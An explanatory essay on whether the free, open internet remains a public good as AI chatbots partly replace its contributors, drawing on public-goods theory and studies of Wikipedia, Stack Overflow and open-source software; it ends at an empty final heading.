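# Is the free, open internet still a public good when AI partly replaces its contributors?

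## What makes the open internet a public good?

The open internet is the part of the web that anyone can read without paying or asking permission. It includes Wikipedia articles, answered programming questions on Stack Overflow, software whose source code anyone may copy and change, and photographs under free licences. People made much of it for strangers, without pay. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI systems trained on this material have partly replaced it by answering questions that people used to post on forums and by writing articles and code. The effect on the open internet depends a good deal on what kind of economic good it is, and economists have a long-standing theory of public goods, which everyone can use and nobody has much reason to pay for.

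### Four kinds of good

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. Its example of a non-excludable good is a streetlight, because the person who pays for it cannot stop it from shining on a neighbour. A good can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four kinds of good.

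| Kind of good | Does use leave less for others? | Can someone shut people out? | Online example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A domain name, which has one holder at a time |
| Club good | No | Yes | A newspaper behind a paywall |
| Common-pool resource | Yes | Not easily | The hours of volunteers who check edits that anyone may submit |
| Public good | No | Not easily | A Wikipedia article |

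"Public" here has nothing to do with government. A charity runs Wikipedia, and its articles are public goods all the same.

The economist Paul Samuelson put the definition in symbols in a 1955 paper, which *Social Goods*, a collection of definitions from the nonprofit KEI, quotes at length. If two people share a loaf, their portions add up to the whole, so x₁ + x₂ = X. If two people watch an outdoor circus, each gets all of it, so x₁ = x₂ = X. Samuelson called this a "strong polar case" and thought many real examples were blends of the two extremes.

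Goods can also change category. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology made it practical to lock out people who had not paid. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom treated excludability and rivalry as matters of degree that depend on technology and institutions. Paniagua concludes in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020) that a good's public status is open to contest once somebody builds a device that excludes people.

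Most of the web would be technically easy to restrict access to. Wikipedia could require a login tomorrow, but its licence lets anyone copy and republish its text, so the copies would remain open. A thread on a company's forum, under terms that forbid copying, stays open only as long as the company allows it.

### The network, the sites and the material

The internet as a whole does not meet the definition of a public good. Households lose their connection when they stop paying, and the Stanford Encyclopedia groups the internet with toll roads, which an owner can close and traffic can clog.

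*Untangling the Web* (Hess, 1996) distinguishes four shared resources that people call the internet: the technical network, the budgets that pay for it, the information on it and the communities that form there. The network is rivalrous because bandwidth that one user takes is unavailable to others at that moment, and too many users at once cause congestion. It recovers from overuse faster than a fishery, since a network manager can buy more capacity within days or weeks.

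Websites have the same problem. Wikipedia is free to read, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts it, pays for the servers that deliver the pages. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) cites figures the foundation published in April 2025. Crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages automatically, produced 65 percent of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, and the bandwidth used to download its images and other media had grown by half since January 2024.

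Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, distinguish the facility that stores information (a library, a server) from the artifact (a book, a web page) and the idea it contains. Two people cannot borrow the same printed volume at the same time, but any number can open the same web page, and having an idea does not use it up. They describe digital information as "generally nonsubtractive", though subject to congestion.

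A reader still needs a device and a connection. The philosopher Angela Kallhoff compares this to a ship's captain, who needs a boat to benefit from a lighthouse. The lighthouse is still a public good because nobody restricts which ships may use its light.

The shared material comes close to a pure public good, but nearly everything that produces and carries it can run out, including server capacity, money, and the free time of the people who answer questions and check edits. Readers' attention is limited too. In 1996, Hess thought the main problem with online information was pollution, meaning unreliable data and a surplus of useless data.

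The usual name for this material is the digital commons. *Digital commons* (Dulong de Rosnay and Stalder, 2020) uses the term for data, information, culture and knowledge that people create or maintain online. Noroozian and colleagues also include the communities that curate, annotate and update the collections. This wider definition is better for judging the effects of AI, because under the narrower one a commons could look healthy after everyone who maintained it had left.

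The word "commons" is also misleading. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to all, which herders ruin because each of them gains by adding another animal. Noroozian and colleagues see a resemblance in how AI developers draw on shared material and return little. The comparison fits servers and volunteers, because too much demand can exhaust them, but it doesn't fit text, because copying an encyclopedia article a million times leaves it unchanged. The risk to the article is that people stop writing or correcting it.

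### Why self-interest stops short

A society has the right amount of a public good when one more unit costs exactly what it is worth to everybody together. If G is the amount, MBᵢ the benefit that person i gets from one more unit, and MC the cost of that unit, the efficiency condition is:

MB₁(G) + MB₂(G) + … + MBₙ(G) = MC(G)

The same unit of a public good reaches everyone, so its benefits add up across people. For a private good, one buyer gets each unit, so it is enough that this buyer's benefit covers the cost.

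Suppose a programmer whose time is worth $20 an hour is writing a public guide to a piece of software. The first hour solves her own problem, which is worth $25 to her, and saves each of 1,000 strangers ten cents' worth of trouble. A second hour is worth $5 to her and five cents to each stranger. A third is worth nothing to her and two cents to each stranger. The hours' total benefits are $125, $55 and $20 respectively. Each at least covers the $20 cost of her time, so the efficient guide takes three hours. If she considers only her own benefit, she stops after one.

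A self-interested contributor works until her own marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, MBᵢ(G) = MC(G), ignoring the benefit to everyone else. Each improvement adds less benefit as the guide gets better, so she always stops too early. Other people don't fill the gap, because once the person who values the guide most has stopped, anyone who values it less and whose time is worth the same has no selfish reason to add to it.

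The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a two-person example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If Sally is willing to pay, Bob gains 25 by splitting the cost with her and 100 by letting her pay for it all. If she isn't, he loses 50 by building the station alone and gets nothing by keeping his money. Either way, Bob does better by not paying. Sally faces the same choice, so nobody builds the station, though both want it. Economists call this free-riding, enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it or produce it.

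Charging for access could fund a public good, but it would also exclude some users. James Buchanan's chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods* explains that this is inefficient because an additional user of a pure public good adds nothing to its cost. A price high enough to pay the programmer turns away people she could have helped at no extra cost. Samuelson's *Diagrammatic Exposition of a Theory of Public Expenditure* held that no decentralized market or voting mechanism could reach the optimum. Part of the difficulty is that only users know what the good is worth to them, and anyone who expects to pay according to their answer has a motive to understate it. Economists have designed schemes that reward honest answers, but these need large side payments.

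People give more than this theory predicts. In the standard laboratory experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Pure self-interest implies giving nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contributions typically reach 40 to 60 percent of the optimum, then decline as the game repeats, though never to zero. Experiments with a few students are weak evidence about a site with millions of readers, but Wikipedia's existence also suggests that people give more than the theory predicts. Contributors evidently have motives besides their own use of the result.

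The theory may fit companies better than volunteers. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI worsens free-riding, because taking shared information is free while providing it remains expensive. The well-resourced organisations best able to exploit a popular software library or open model then benefit disproportionately from it and contribute least to its upkeep.

### The archive and the flow

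Free-riding does no damage to pages that already exist. Its effect, if it has one, is on the pages that nobody writes. It helps, then, to separate the archive, meaning everything that people have already shared, from the flow, meaning the new contributions that extend and correct it. (Hess and Ostrom also write about flows, but theirs are what users take out of a resource. Here the word means what people put in.)

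An archive can stay free to everyone even as people stop contributing to it. An answer from 2015 about a programming language will still be free online after the language has changed so much that the answer is wrong.

A drop in contributions can go unnoticed at first because the existing archive shrinks slowly. If an archive has 100 units of useful content and a tenth goes out of date every year, it needs 10 new units a year to stay the same size. If contributions halve, each year's archive is nine tenths of the previous year's plus 5. It falls to 95 after one year, about 80 after five and about 67 after ten, and eventually levels off at 50, which is the yearly flow of contributions divided by the rate of ageing. Hardly any reader would notice the change in the first year. The rate of ageing matters as much as the flow, so a site about software would decline much faster than one about medieval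 history. In both cases, the problem shows up in the number of new contributions before it shows up in the archive's size or popularity.

Activity on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT appeared, but *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this does not prove people know less or think less. The same reasoning may now take place in private chats and internal company wikis, where researchers cannot observe it. That move would still be a loss to the public good, because other people with the same problem cannot find a solution that stays in a private chat.

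### What AI changes, and how to test it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, code or sound after training on very large collections of existing examples. Noroozian and colleagues argue that today's models would not exist without the digital commons. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people type questions to one of these models and gives each answer to the person who asked, without publishing it. The service is usually a club good, since the company can refuse anyone. AI search summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, appear above the list of links and can answer a question before the reader opens any of them. Search engines have long used crawlers to index the web, and AI companies now use them to gather training material and to fetch pages while a chatbot composes an answer.

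Generative AI does not have to harm the commons. Noroozian and colleagues expect that it could also translate collections, improve their catalogues and help people make things they later share.

Four tests can show whether the open internet is still a public good. The first is whether access is still open, or whether sites have put up logins and paywalls that shut out ordinary readers along with crawlers. The second is whether use still does no harm to others. It does harm when automated traffic slows a site for people, or when volunteers have to spend hours checking generated submissions. These two tests come from the economic definition of a public good, which doesn't cover quality. A web full of nonsense would meet it if the nonsense were free and inexhaustible, so the third test is whether readers can still find the material and trust it. The fourth is whether people are still renewing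 it, which should be measured by counting new contributions, because the archive will look much the same for years after they stop.

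## Who benefits from open sharing, and who does the contributing?

Most people who benefit from a public guide or forum answer read it and leave without posting. Online communities call them lurkers. Contributors rarely hear from these readers, so they have little idea how much good their work does.

### How many people only read?

According to the 1% rule, the best-known estimate, about 1 percent of people in an online community create material, 9 percent edit it or reply to it, and 90 percent only read. The bloggers Ben McConnell and Jackie Huba coined the term in 2006. It is a rule of thumb, and the real shares vary with the subject and with what a site demands of its members. In a 2014 analysis, posting patterns in four online health support groups fitted the rule. But it describes one community at a time, and people who only read on one site may post often on another. In a comparison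 of several communities, 84 percent of members posted in some and only read in others. BBC research in 2012 classed only 23 percent of the population as lurkers.

Wikipedia's readers outnumber its writers by more than the rule implies. QOSHE's *Can Wikipedia survive the age of AI?* (2026) reports nearly 15 billion views a month from more than 1.5 billion devices. Even if a million people edited in a month, they would amount to less than a tenth of 1 percent of the number of devices. Many readers own several devices, but contributors would still be a very small share. Stack Overflow displays a view count on each question, and a popular one can have hundreds of thousands of views and a dozen answers.

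### Why contributors cannot see the benefit

In August 2000 the programmer Bryan Warnock wrote to a mailing list about the Perl programming language that people can learn little about a post from a lack of replies. The post may be correct and complete, so that nobody has anything to add, or such nonsense that nobody bothers to object. Perhaps nobody read it, nobody understood it and nobody wants to ask, or nobody cares. This is now called Warnock's dilemma.

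Good answers get especially little feedback, because readers have a reason to write when they spot a mistake but not when their problem is solved. The replies a contributor gets therefore come from a biased sample of readers. For most of its history, Stack Overflow also required readers to open an account and earn some reputation before they could vote for an answer. View counts help, but they don't show whether the page was useful.

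Suppose somebody takes 20 minutes to write an answer that saves 5,000 readers three minutes each, or 250 hours in total. If only three readers leave a thank-you, the writer has evidence of only nine minutes saved, and might reasonably decide not to bother next time. The lack of feedback would matter even to a generous writer, since people tend to contribute more when they know they have an audience.

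The writer saved readers 250 hours only if they would otherwise have found nothing as good. If someone else would have posted an equally good answer after the first 200 readers, the writer saved those 200 people ten hours in total, and the other 4,800 would have found the other answer. Putting a price on Wikipedia or open-source software is hard for the same reason, because the result depends on what people would do without them.

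### What is free material worth?

Gross domestic product, the standard measure of an economy's output, is a poor measure of how much readers benefit from free sharing. When readers moved from printed encyclopedias to Wikipedia, they stopped paying and got more to read, so the encyclopedia trade's contribution to GDP fell while readers were better off. In *Measuring Welfare with Massive Online Choice Experiments*, Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Gannamaneni (2018) offered 8,514 Americans a choice between keeping Wikipedia and going without it for a year in return for money. The offers ranged from $1 to $50,000, and about 500 people saw each one. More people took the money as the offer rose, and the researchers estimated that half would do so at $150 (95 percent confidence interval $124 to $182). They estimated Wikipedia's total consumer surplus, the value that people get from something beyond what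 they pay for it, at about $50 billion a year in the United States.

The $50 billion is a rough estimate. It is roughly $150 multiplied by the whole US population, including small children. The survey offered no amounts between $100 and $1,000, so the $150 comes from a curve drawn across that gap. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost Wikipedia or received any money. However, the researchers ran other experiments with real payments and found that hypothetical choices usually gave lower values.

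The wording of the question matters more, because people generally want more money to give something up than they would pay to keep it. In a survey of 16,432 French speakers, the average amount people would pay for a free Wikipedia without advertising was €5.64 a year. That question resembles a donation request, which invites free-riding, so the average probably understates the value. Answers to the American question aren't limited by people's budgets, since nobody has to pay, so neither number is the "true" value.

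Adding up the values of many goods makes the estimates less reliable. econlife's *Monetizing digital services* (2023) reported an estimate of $1.29 trillion for ten digital goods in the United States. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, found that the median American would need $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year, $8,414 to give up email and $3,648 to give up online maps. Those three sums come to $29,592, which is more than many Americans earn in a year. Coyle and Nguyen (2023), in *Free Digital Products and Aggregate Economic Measurement*, ran similar surveys in Britain on 30 products and concluded that such totals are unreliable because respondents face no budget constraint. They also found that the value people put on "social media" did not equal the sum of the values they put on the separate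 platforms, and that people usually wanted less than twelve times as much to give up a product for a year as for a month. Their surveys are better evidence that people value free products highly, and of which ones they value most, than of the products' total value.

The newest use of the method is *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. On average they wanted $124.50 to go without chatbots for a month, which comes to $172 billion a year across 115 million users. That is more than three times the total for Wikipedia, but the two aren't comparable because the chatbot figure uses the mean, which a minority of very keen users pulls up. The median was only about $11 a month. That is roughly $137 a year, close to the $150 for Wikipedia, and would give a total of about $16 billion. The $172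 billion also leaves out effects on people other than the users, so it doesn't subtract anything for public answers that nobody wrote because a chatbot had already solved the problem. Some of the chatbots' value also came from the commons, since the models learned from it.

The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, of Harvard and the University of Toronto, estimated what it would cost to rewrite the open-source software that companies use. Their abstract, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), gives a "supply side" value of $4.15 billion and a "demand side" value of $8.8 trillion. The supply-side figure is the cost of writing all of it again once. The demand-side figure, as Licenseware's *Unlocking Trillions* explains, is the cost if each company had to recreate for itself all the open-source software it relies on. For comparison, worldwide spending on commercial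 software in 2020 was $3.4 trillion, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Open source software worth lot more than you pay for it* (2024).

The larger figure is about 2,000 times the smaller because code is non-rival, and the larger figure counts the same code again for every company that uses it. This implausibly assumes that, without open source, each company would write its own operating system rather than share the expense of developing software, buy a commercial product or go without. The method's results also vary widely. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and software in one programming language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion, according to heise online's *Harvard study*. Tidelift's *Eight trillion dollars* describes how the researchers worked from the size of the code, but a long program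 isn't necessarily a useful one.

Wikipedia has a similar gap between cost and benefit. AcaWiki's *Wikipedia's Economic Value* summarises Jonathan Band and Jonathan Gerafi's 2013 survey of estimates, which put the one-time cost of hiring freelancers to write the encyclopedia again at $6.6 billion to $10.25 billion. Estimates of the benefit to readers ranged from $16.9 billion a year to hundreds of billions. The exact figures aren't very reliable, but in both cases the benefit is well above the cost of production, and nearly all of it goes to people who contributed nothing.

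### Who writes Wikipedia?

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, expected 20 percent of its users to do about 80 percent of the work, but when he counted edits, he found the work far more concentrated. According to Gwern, a writer who publishes statistical analyses online, 524 people, or 0.7 percent of users, had made more than half of all edits, and 1,400 people, or 2 percent, had made 73.4 percent. Wales concluded, as The Phoenix reported, that "a dedicated group of a few hundred volunteers" wrote the encyclopedia.

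In September 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz published a different count, which the blog Technology Liberation Front (2006) quotes at length. For several articles, he measured how many of the letters in the current version each person had written. In the article on the actor Alan Alda, seven of the top ten contributors by number of edits were registered users, nearly all with thousands of edits. Of the top ten by surviving letters, only two had registered, and six had made fewer than 25 edits to the whole site. The person who wrote the largest part of the article on anacondas had edited it twice, and the person who edited it most had apparently left no text in it. Swartz concluded that outsiders provide nearly all the content and that insiders then tidy it up.

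An invented example shows how both men could have counted correctly. An outsider writes 3,000 characters of an article in one edit. An insider then makes nine edits that add 300 characters of links and corrections and move a 1,500-character section down the page. Software that compares versions usually records a move as a deletion and an addition, so the move adds 3,000 characters to the insider's total.

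| What is counted | Outsider's share | Insider's share |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 10% | 90% |
| Characters changed | 48% | 52% |
| Characters in the final article | 91% | 9% |

Edit counts also understate the contributions of people who draft elsewhere and paste in the finished text. In *Outsider Contributions*, Reagle described working that way himself and hoped someone would replicate Swartz's result.

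Kittur, Chi and colleagues, in *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, soon tested both accounts on every revision up to July 2006, more than 58 million in all. The trend in edits went against Wales. Administrators, trusted users with extra powers, made 59 percent of edits at their peak in late 2002 and 10 percent by 2006. Their share fell because newcomers multiplied, not because administrators slowed down. But the core looked stronger when the researchers counted words changed. People with more than 10,000 edits still accounted for nearly 30 percent of changed words, down from a peak of about 50 percent. They also added 1.81 words for every word they removed, while people with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86.

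That last result counts against Swartz's claim that insiders mostly tidy up, but it doesn't refute his main finding. A ratio of added to removed words doesn't show how many words each group added, and the researchers didn't measure whose words survived. Swartz did, but only for a handful of articles, because he lacked the resources to process the whole site. Later work has mostly confirmed that a small group makes a large share of edits. InformIT cites a 2009 paper by Bongwon Suh and colleagues in which the top 1 percent of editors made 55 percent of edits. *Public Good Superstars* (Hergueux, Algan and Benkler, 2025) likewise starts from the observation that a few people provide many public goods.

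Wikipedia seems to need both groups for different things. Core contributors, who are active for years, do much of the upkeep and write a good share of the text. Occasional contributors, who edit once or a few times, bring knowledge that the core lacks. Technology Liberation Front links this to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's explanation of why such projects work. A physics student can add two paragraphs on particle colliders in ten minutes, but an editor might spend hours finding that student, so letting people pick their own tasks saves time. A few hundred devoted volunteers couldn't do this work alone because they lack the specialist knowledge.

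Contributions to open-source software are more concentrated. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* reports that about 3,000 programmers, 5 percent of those in the data, created over 93 percent of the supply-side value. Losing a few thousand people could therefore do great damage to software. An encyclopedia could also suffer from losing many people who would each have written one good paragraph, and edit counts would barely show that loss. Counts of Stack Overflow posts after ChatGPT's release call for the same caution, because it matters which users left.

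### Does one contribution lead to another?

An occasional contribution may be worth more than its own text if it prompts other people to add to it. In *Cumulative Growth in User-Generated Content Production*, Aaltonen and Seiler (2015) looked for this effect in 1,310 Wikipedia articles about the Roman Empire. They chose a subject on which knowledge changes slowly so that news would not drive the editing. The articles received 62,925 edits between 2002 and 2009, not counting bot edits, vandalism and restorations of older versions. The median edit changed 37 characters, about half a sentence.

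Aaltonen and Seiler compared each Wikipedia article with itself over time, allowing for its popularity and for Wikipedia's overall growth, and found that an article attracted more editors as it got longer. Correcting a paragraph is easier than starting a page, and editors can see what is missing from an existing article. Aaltonen and Seiler estimated that growth over the eight years they studied would have been 45 percent lower without this effect. An earlier draft, *Cumulative Knowledge and Open Source Content Growth* (2014), found that longer articles attracted more editors, but not more editing per person.

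A page might also grow because its subject was becoming more popular, which would attract editors whatever the page's length. Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues (2020), in *Externalities in Knowledge Production*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. In August 2014 they added about 2,000 characters and some photographs to a randomly chosen half of the pages on 60 medium-sized Spanish cities in the French, German, Italian and Dutch Wikipedias. One Dutch editor deleted all the Dutch additions within 24 hours, so the main analysis used the 180 pages in the other three languages.

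The longer pages attracted more editors and more edits for two years, but most of these edits only adjusted the new text. After four years the pages were still longer, but only by about the 2,000 characters the researchers had added. The experiment couldn't rule out a change in growth smaller than about 13 percent, but the researchers estimate that it would easily have detected an effect half the size of Aaltonen and Seiler's.

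The experiment is the stronger evidence about cause, though it covers a narrow kind of page. When nobody writes a paragraph for an established page like these, readers lose roughly that paragraph and some small corrections, but the loss doesn't lead to a long decline. This may not hold for a page that nobody has started, because the first contributor gives everyone else something to correct.

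## Why did people contribute without pay?

In the standard theory of free-riding, a large site should attract no more contributors than a small one. *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2007) describes a version in which everyone who uses a public good decides whether to contribute at a fixed cost. A contributor gets a slightly better public good for her own use and a "warm glow", the pleasure of giving. Each contribution improves the good by less than the one before, so after a certain number nobody else finds it worth the cost. That number doesn't depend on how many people use the good. If a town of 1,000 people produces 100 contributors, a country of 100 million also produces 100, and the share of people who contribute falls towards zero.

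The largest sites on the web drew the most contributions. Wikipedia was the world's sixth most popular website in 2015 and had more than 55 million registered editors (Gallus, 2017, *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*). Part of the reason is that a big site has more users who know something worth adding. The rest must come from motives that the standard theory leaves out.

### The contributor's decision

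A person contributes if the benefits she cares about are at least as large as the cost:

b + (a × n × v) + r ≥ c

Here b is the contribution's value to her for her own use, n is the number of readers, v is the average benefit to each, and a is the weight she gives to a stranger's benefit compared with her own. The term r is her personal reward, such as reputation, enjoyment or money, and c is what she gives up to contribute, mostly her time.

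In the earlier example, the programmer's second hour on her guide cost $20 and was worth $5 to her and five cents to each of 1,000 strangers. If she counts a stranger's dollar as 30 cents of her own, the strangers add $15 and she just breaks even. If she then comes to believe that half the strangers have left, whether or not they have, her total falls to $12.50, and she won't put in that hour unless some personal reward is worth at least $7.50 to her. If she counted a stranger's dollar as a full dollar of her own, she would do the efficient amount of work.

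Some people contributed to solve a problem of their own. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) traces the origins of four open-source programs, three of which began with somebody's problem at work. Brian Behlendorf ran the web server for *Wired* magazine's site and was frustrated that the university group behind his server software responded slowly to suggested fixes. He and six others set up a mailing list to collect the fixes, and their work became Apache. Larry Wall wrote the Perl language because he had to produce reports from two computers, and Eric Allman wrote an early version of Sendmail to pass messages between incompatible networks at Berkeley. For people like these, much of the effort was already part of the job. Linus Torvalds started the fourth program, Linux, mainly out of curiosity.

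On a question-and-answer site, people with a problem post a question, and the question and its answers stay up for everyone else.

**Concern for readers.** Lerner and Tirole doubted that altruism explained much in software, because many of the beneficiaries are well-off people or Fortune 500 companies, and programmers have no obvious reason to be more generous than anyone else. Altruism probably matters more for Wikipedia, where most editors are anonymous. Caring about readers also differs from warm glow, which a contributor can feel no matter how many people read her work.

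**Reputation and careers.** Lerner and Tirole treated the hope of a better job and the wish for peers' respect as one motive, because both depend on showing talent to an audience. They argued that this motive is stronger when the audience can see the work, when effort makes a large difference to the result, and when the result reveals a lot about talent. Programmers therefore prefer projects that other programmers follow, so the same project can succeed or fail depending on whether people expect others to join.

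Xu, Nian and Cabral, in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, tested whether career motives drive contributions to Stack Overflow by following users who found a new job. These users cut reputation-earning activity by 23.7 percent and other activity by 7.4 percent. A new job leaves less spare time for both, so the evidence for career motives is the difference between the two declines. That difference would overstate career motives if reputation-earning activity also takes more effort.

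People who answered questions about Apache often learned something themselves, and helping took little effort, according to research that Lerner and Tirole cite. Others enjoy the work or want to return a favour. They may return it by helping a stranger, which researchers call generalised reciprocity.

Some people who publish free pages earn advertising income. At an illustrative rate of $10 per thousand visits, a page with 50,000 visits brings in $500. For these publishers, r rises and falls directly with the number of visits. Paying volunteers is riskier, because money tends to crowd out the motives people already have, while symbolic recognition can strengthen them, according to earlier research reviewed in *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026).

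### What happened when Chinese Wikipedia lost its largest audience

The best-known evidence on audience size comes from the Chinese government's block of Wikipedia in mainland China, which began on October 19, 2005 and lasted nearly a year. Two blocks in 2004 had ended within three weeks, so many people expected this one to end soon. On October 31 a server upgrade in Korea accidentally let mainland users back in, but the government blocked them again within hours, and editors concluded that the block was permanent.

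People in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still read and edit the site. Zhang and Zhu used its complete editing history to measure how much text each registered contributor added and deleted every week, leaving out administrators and bots. They compared what contributors outside the mainland did before October 19 with what they did after October 31. The standard theory implies that these people should have done more, because they had fewer others to leave the work to.

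Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, reported that after Chinese Wikipedia was blocked in mainland China, contributions from people who could still edit fell by 42.8 percent on average. The fall was larger among contributors who valued social benefits more. Zhang and Zhu argue that a larger group makes any one contribution less necessary, but also more satisfying because more people benefit. On Chinese Wikipedia the second effect was evidently stronger.

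The experiment is good evidence that people contribute less when their community shrinks, but weaker evidence about the effect of losing readers, because the mainland's readers and editors disappeared together. *Shocking the Crowd* (Zhang, Livneh and colleagues, 2017) found that activity fell more on articles that had lost a larger share of their editors. Conflict on the affected articles also fell, and fewer people did more of the remaining work. Some of the remaining editors may have stopped because they had nobody left to argue with or no new paragraphs to correct. The difference between losing readers and losing editors matters for AI because a chatbot could take away a site's readers while leaving most of its editors.

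People also tend to edit less once their first enthusiasm fades, and in a before-and-after comparison this can look like an effect of the block. Zhang and Zhu considered this, and their result held up in a series of robustness checks. The 42.8 percent is an average per person. The number of new contributors soon grew faster than before the block, probably because of the publicity, so the encyclopedia as a whole didn't shrink by that much. These editors could easily learn that their audience had gone, but people whose readers gradually move to chatbots may not notice for years.

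### Does recognition keep people contributing?

Several experiments have changed the personal reward directly by giving randomly chosen contributors a sign of appreciation. Because the choice is random, any later difference between these contributors and the rest is probably due to the recognition.

Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, selected 200 editors from the most active 1 percent on English Wikipedia. None had ever received a "barnstar", a badge that editors give one another. The researchers gave barnstars to 100 of these editors. Over the next 90 days, the median recipient was 60 percent more productive than the median editor without one. Five of the recipients stopped editing, compared with 14 of the other 100.

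Gallus ran a larger experiment on German Wikipedia with 4,007 newcomers. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she gave an award to 150 randomly chosen newcomers who had made at least two edits over at least five days. In the month after the award, 42 percent of recipients were active, compared with 35 percent of the other newcomers. The difference was still about three points in the fourth quarter after the award, but it was no longer statistically significant by the fifth. Nearly all the recipients used pseudonyms, so the award could hardly have helped their careers. Recipients were also more likely than the other newcomers to join discussions with other editors (19 percent compared with 13), which suggests that some had begun to see themselves as members of a community.

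Wachs and colleagues tested the effect of a very small reward, an anonymous upvote. Between June and October 2022 they upvoted randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 28.8 percent of those who received an upvote had asked another question, compared with 27.1 percent of those who didn't, and 18.4 percent had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3 percent. A second upvote made no detectable difference. Upvotes also move a question up the site's rankings, and the upvoted questions were more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that getting an answer could account for up to two thirds of the effect on answering others, but only about a fifth of the effect on asking again.

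These effects are small, and about a third of the sampled questions dropped out of the data, mostly through deletion. Upvoted questions were slightly less likely to drop out. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about the missing users, the overall effects on asking and answering could be zero, though the effect of a single upvote would still be positive.

Invitations have worked less well. For *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods* (2024), Chen, Farzan and colleagues emailed about 4,000 academic economists to ask them to comment on Wikipedia articles. Of those who got the basic message, 45 percent said they were willing, compared with 51 percent when the message said that the article matched their expertise. None of the variations had a significant effect on how much people contributed. The design in their 2018 plan, *Motivating Contributions to Public Information Goods*,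 also varied how many readers the experts could expect. So a message about audience size didn't change contributions the way the Chinese block appeared to. But one sentence in an email is a much weaker treatment than losing a community, and these economists weren't already editors.

Recognition may also motivate contributors less than it used to. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) tested awards on Reddit and found no positive effect on effort, although an earlier Reddit experiment had found one. Low-effort signals such as awards may mean less when users can't be sure a person sent them. But the new experiment divided its participants among nine conditions, so it may have been too small to detect an effect. Its awards were also signed and came with messages, so recipients may have taken them as invitations to chat.

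### From reader to regular contributor

Most regular contributors were readers first. A reader notices a mistake and makes one small edit, or can't find an answer and asks one question. Somebody replies, and the newcomer may come back. One of Gallus's award winners wrote that they "initially only wanted to make a few corrections" and were now working on a first article.

Most contributors drop out. Among first-time askers in Wachs and colleagues' data who got no upvote from the experiment, about 16 percent asked another question within four weeks, and 7 or 8 percent answered someone else's. Lerner and Tirole cite a study of 3,149 open-source projects in which more than three quarters of the nearly 13,000 contributors had contributed only once.

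Wikipedia has tried to help newcomers start editing. Wikimedia's *Document past interventions' impact on constructive activation* reports the results mainly as the share of new accounts that make an edit on their first day and don't have it undone within two days. Suggesting articles to improve raised this share from 16.1 to 20.4 percent on four language editions. A simpler task, adding a link, raised it from 20.7 to 24.2 percent on ten editions. The Signpost (2024), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported on a larger test of a homepage with such suggestions. Newcomers given the homepage were more likely to make a first edit, but they were no more likely to return and made no more constructive edits over 15 days.

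People who didn't arrive with something to fix are harder to recruit. When Wikimedia asked donors to open accounts, only 4.6 percent of those accounts made an edit within a day, compared with the usual 26 to 36 percent on those editions. The homepage made people who were already in the middle of an edit when they registered less likely to complete a lasting one, perhaps because it distracted them.

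The number of visitors therefore matters even to a site that earns nothing from them. Suppose a site has 10 million readers, one in 1,000 opens an account, a fifth of those make a lasting edit, and a tenth of those become regulars. The site gains 200 regulars. If it loses 30 percent of its readers and the rest behave as before, it gains 140. The loss of new regulars would be smaller if the readers who left only wanted a quick fact, and larger if they had unusual problems. Either way, it would be hard to notice for some time because the existing regulars would still be contributing.

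### Which motives could AI change?

AI could affect every term in the inequality, and not always in the same direction.

| Term | What AI could do | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Own benefit (b) | Solve the problem in a private chat | Fewer public questions, especially of the kinds that chatbots answer well |
| Concern for readers (a × n × v) | Give readers the material without a visit to the page | Less work from people who watch their audience figures |
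| Personal reward (r) | Reduce votes and advertising income, and make polished work weaker proof of skill | Larger cuts by career-minded contributors and advertising-funded sites than by people who enjoy the work |
| Cost (c) | Draft, translate and correct text or code | More contributions, especially from newcomers |

The weight a could fall too, if contributors resent that companies train models on their work.

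Questions should drop first, because a person with a problem can switch to a chatbot the same day. Answers could fall later. Wachs and colleagues' results suggest that being helped makes people more willing to help others. If so, each question that nobody asks in public is also a lost chance to recruit someone who would later answer.

It is harder to predict how AI will affect people who contribute out of concern for readers, because AI could increase the number of people who benefit from a page while reducing the number who visit it. Contributors who knew this might carry on, but those who judged by views and thank-you notes would think that fewer people cared.

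Easier drafting works against all these losses, so the inequality alone doesn't determine whether total contributions will rise or fall. It does suggest that sites people visit mainly for an answer will lose more than communities whose members also come for one another's company.

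## Do people contribute less when they can ask a chatbot?

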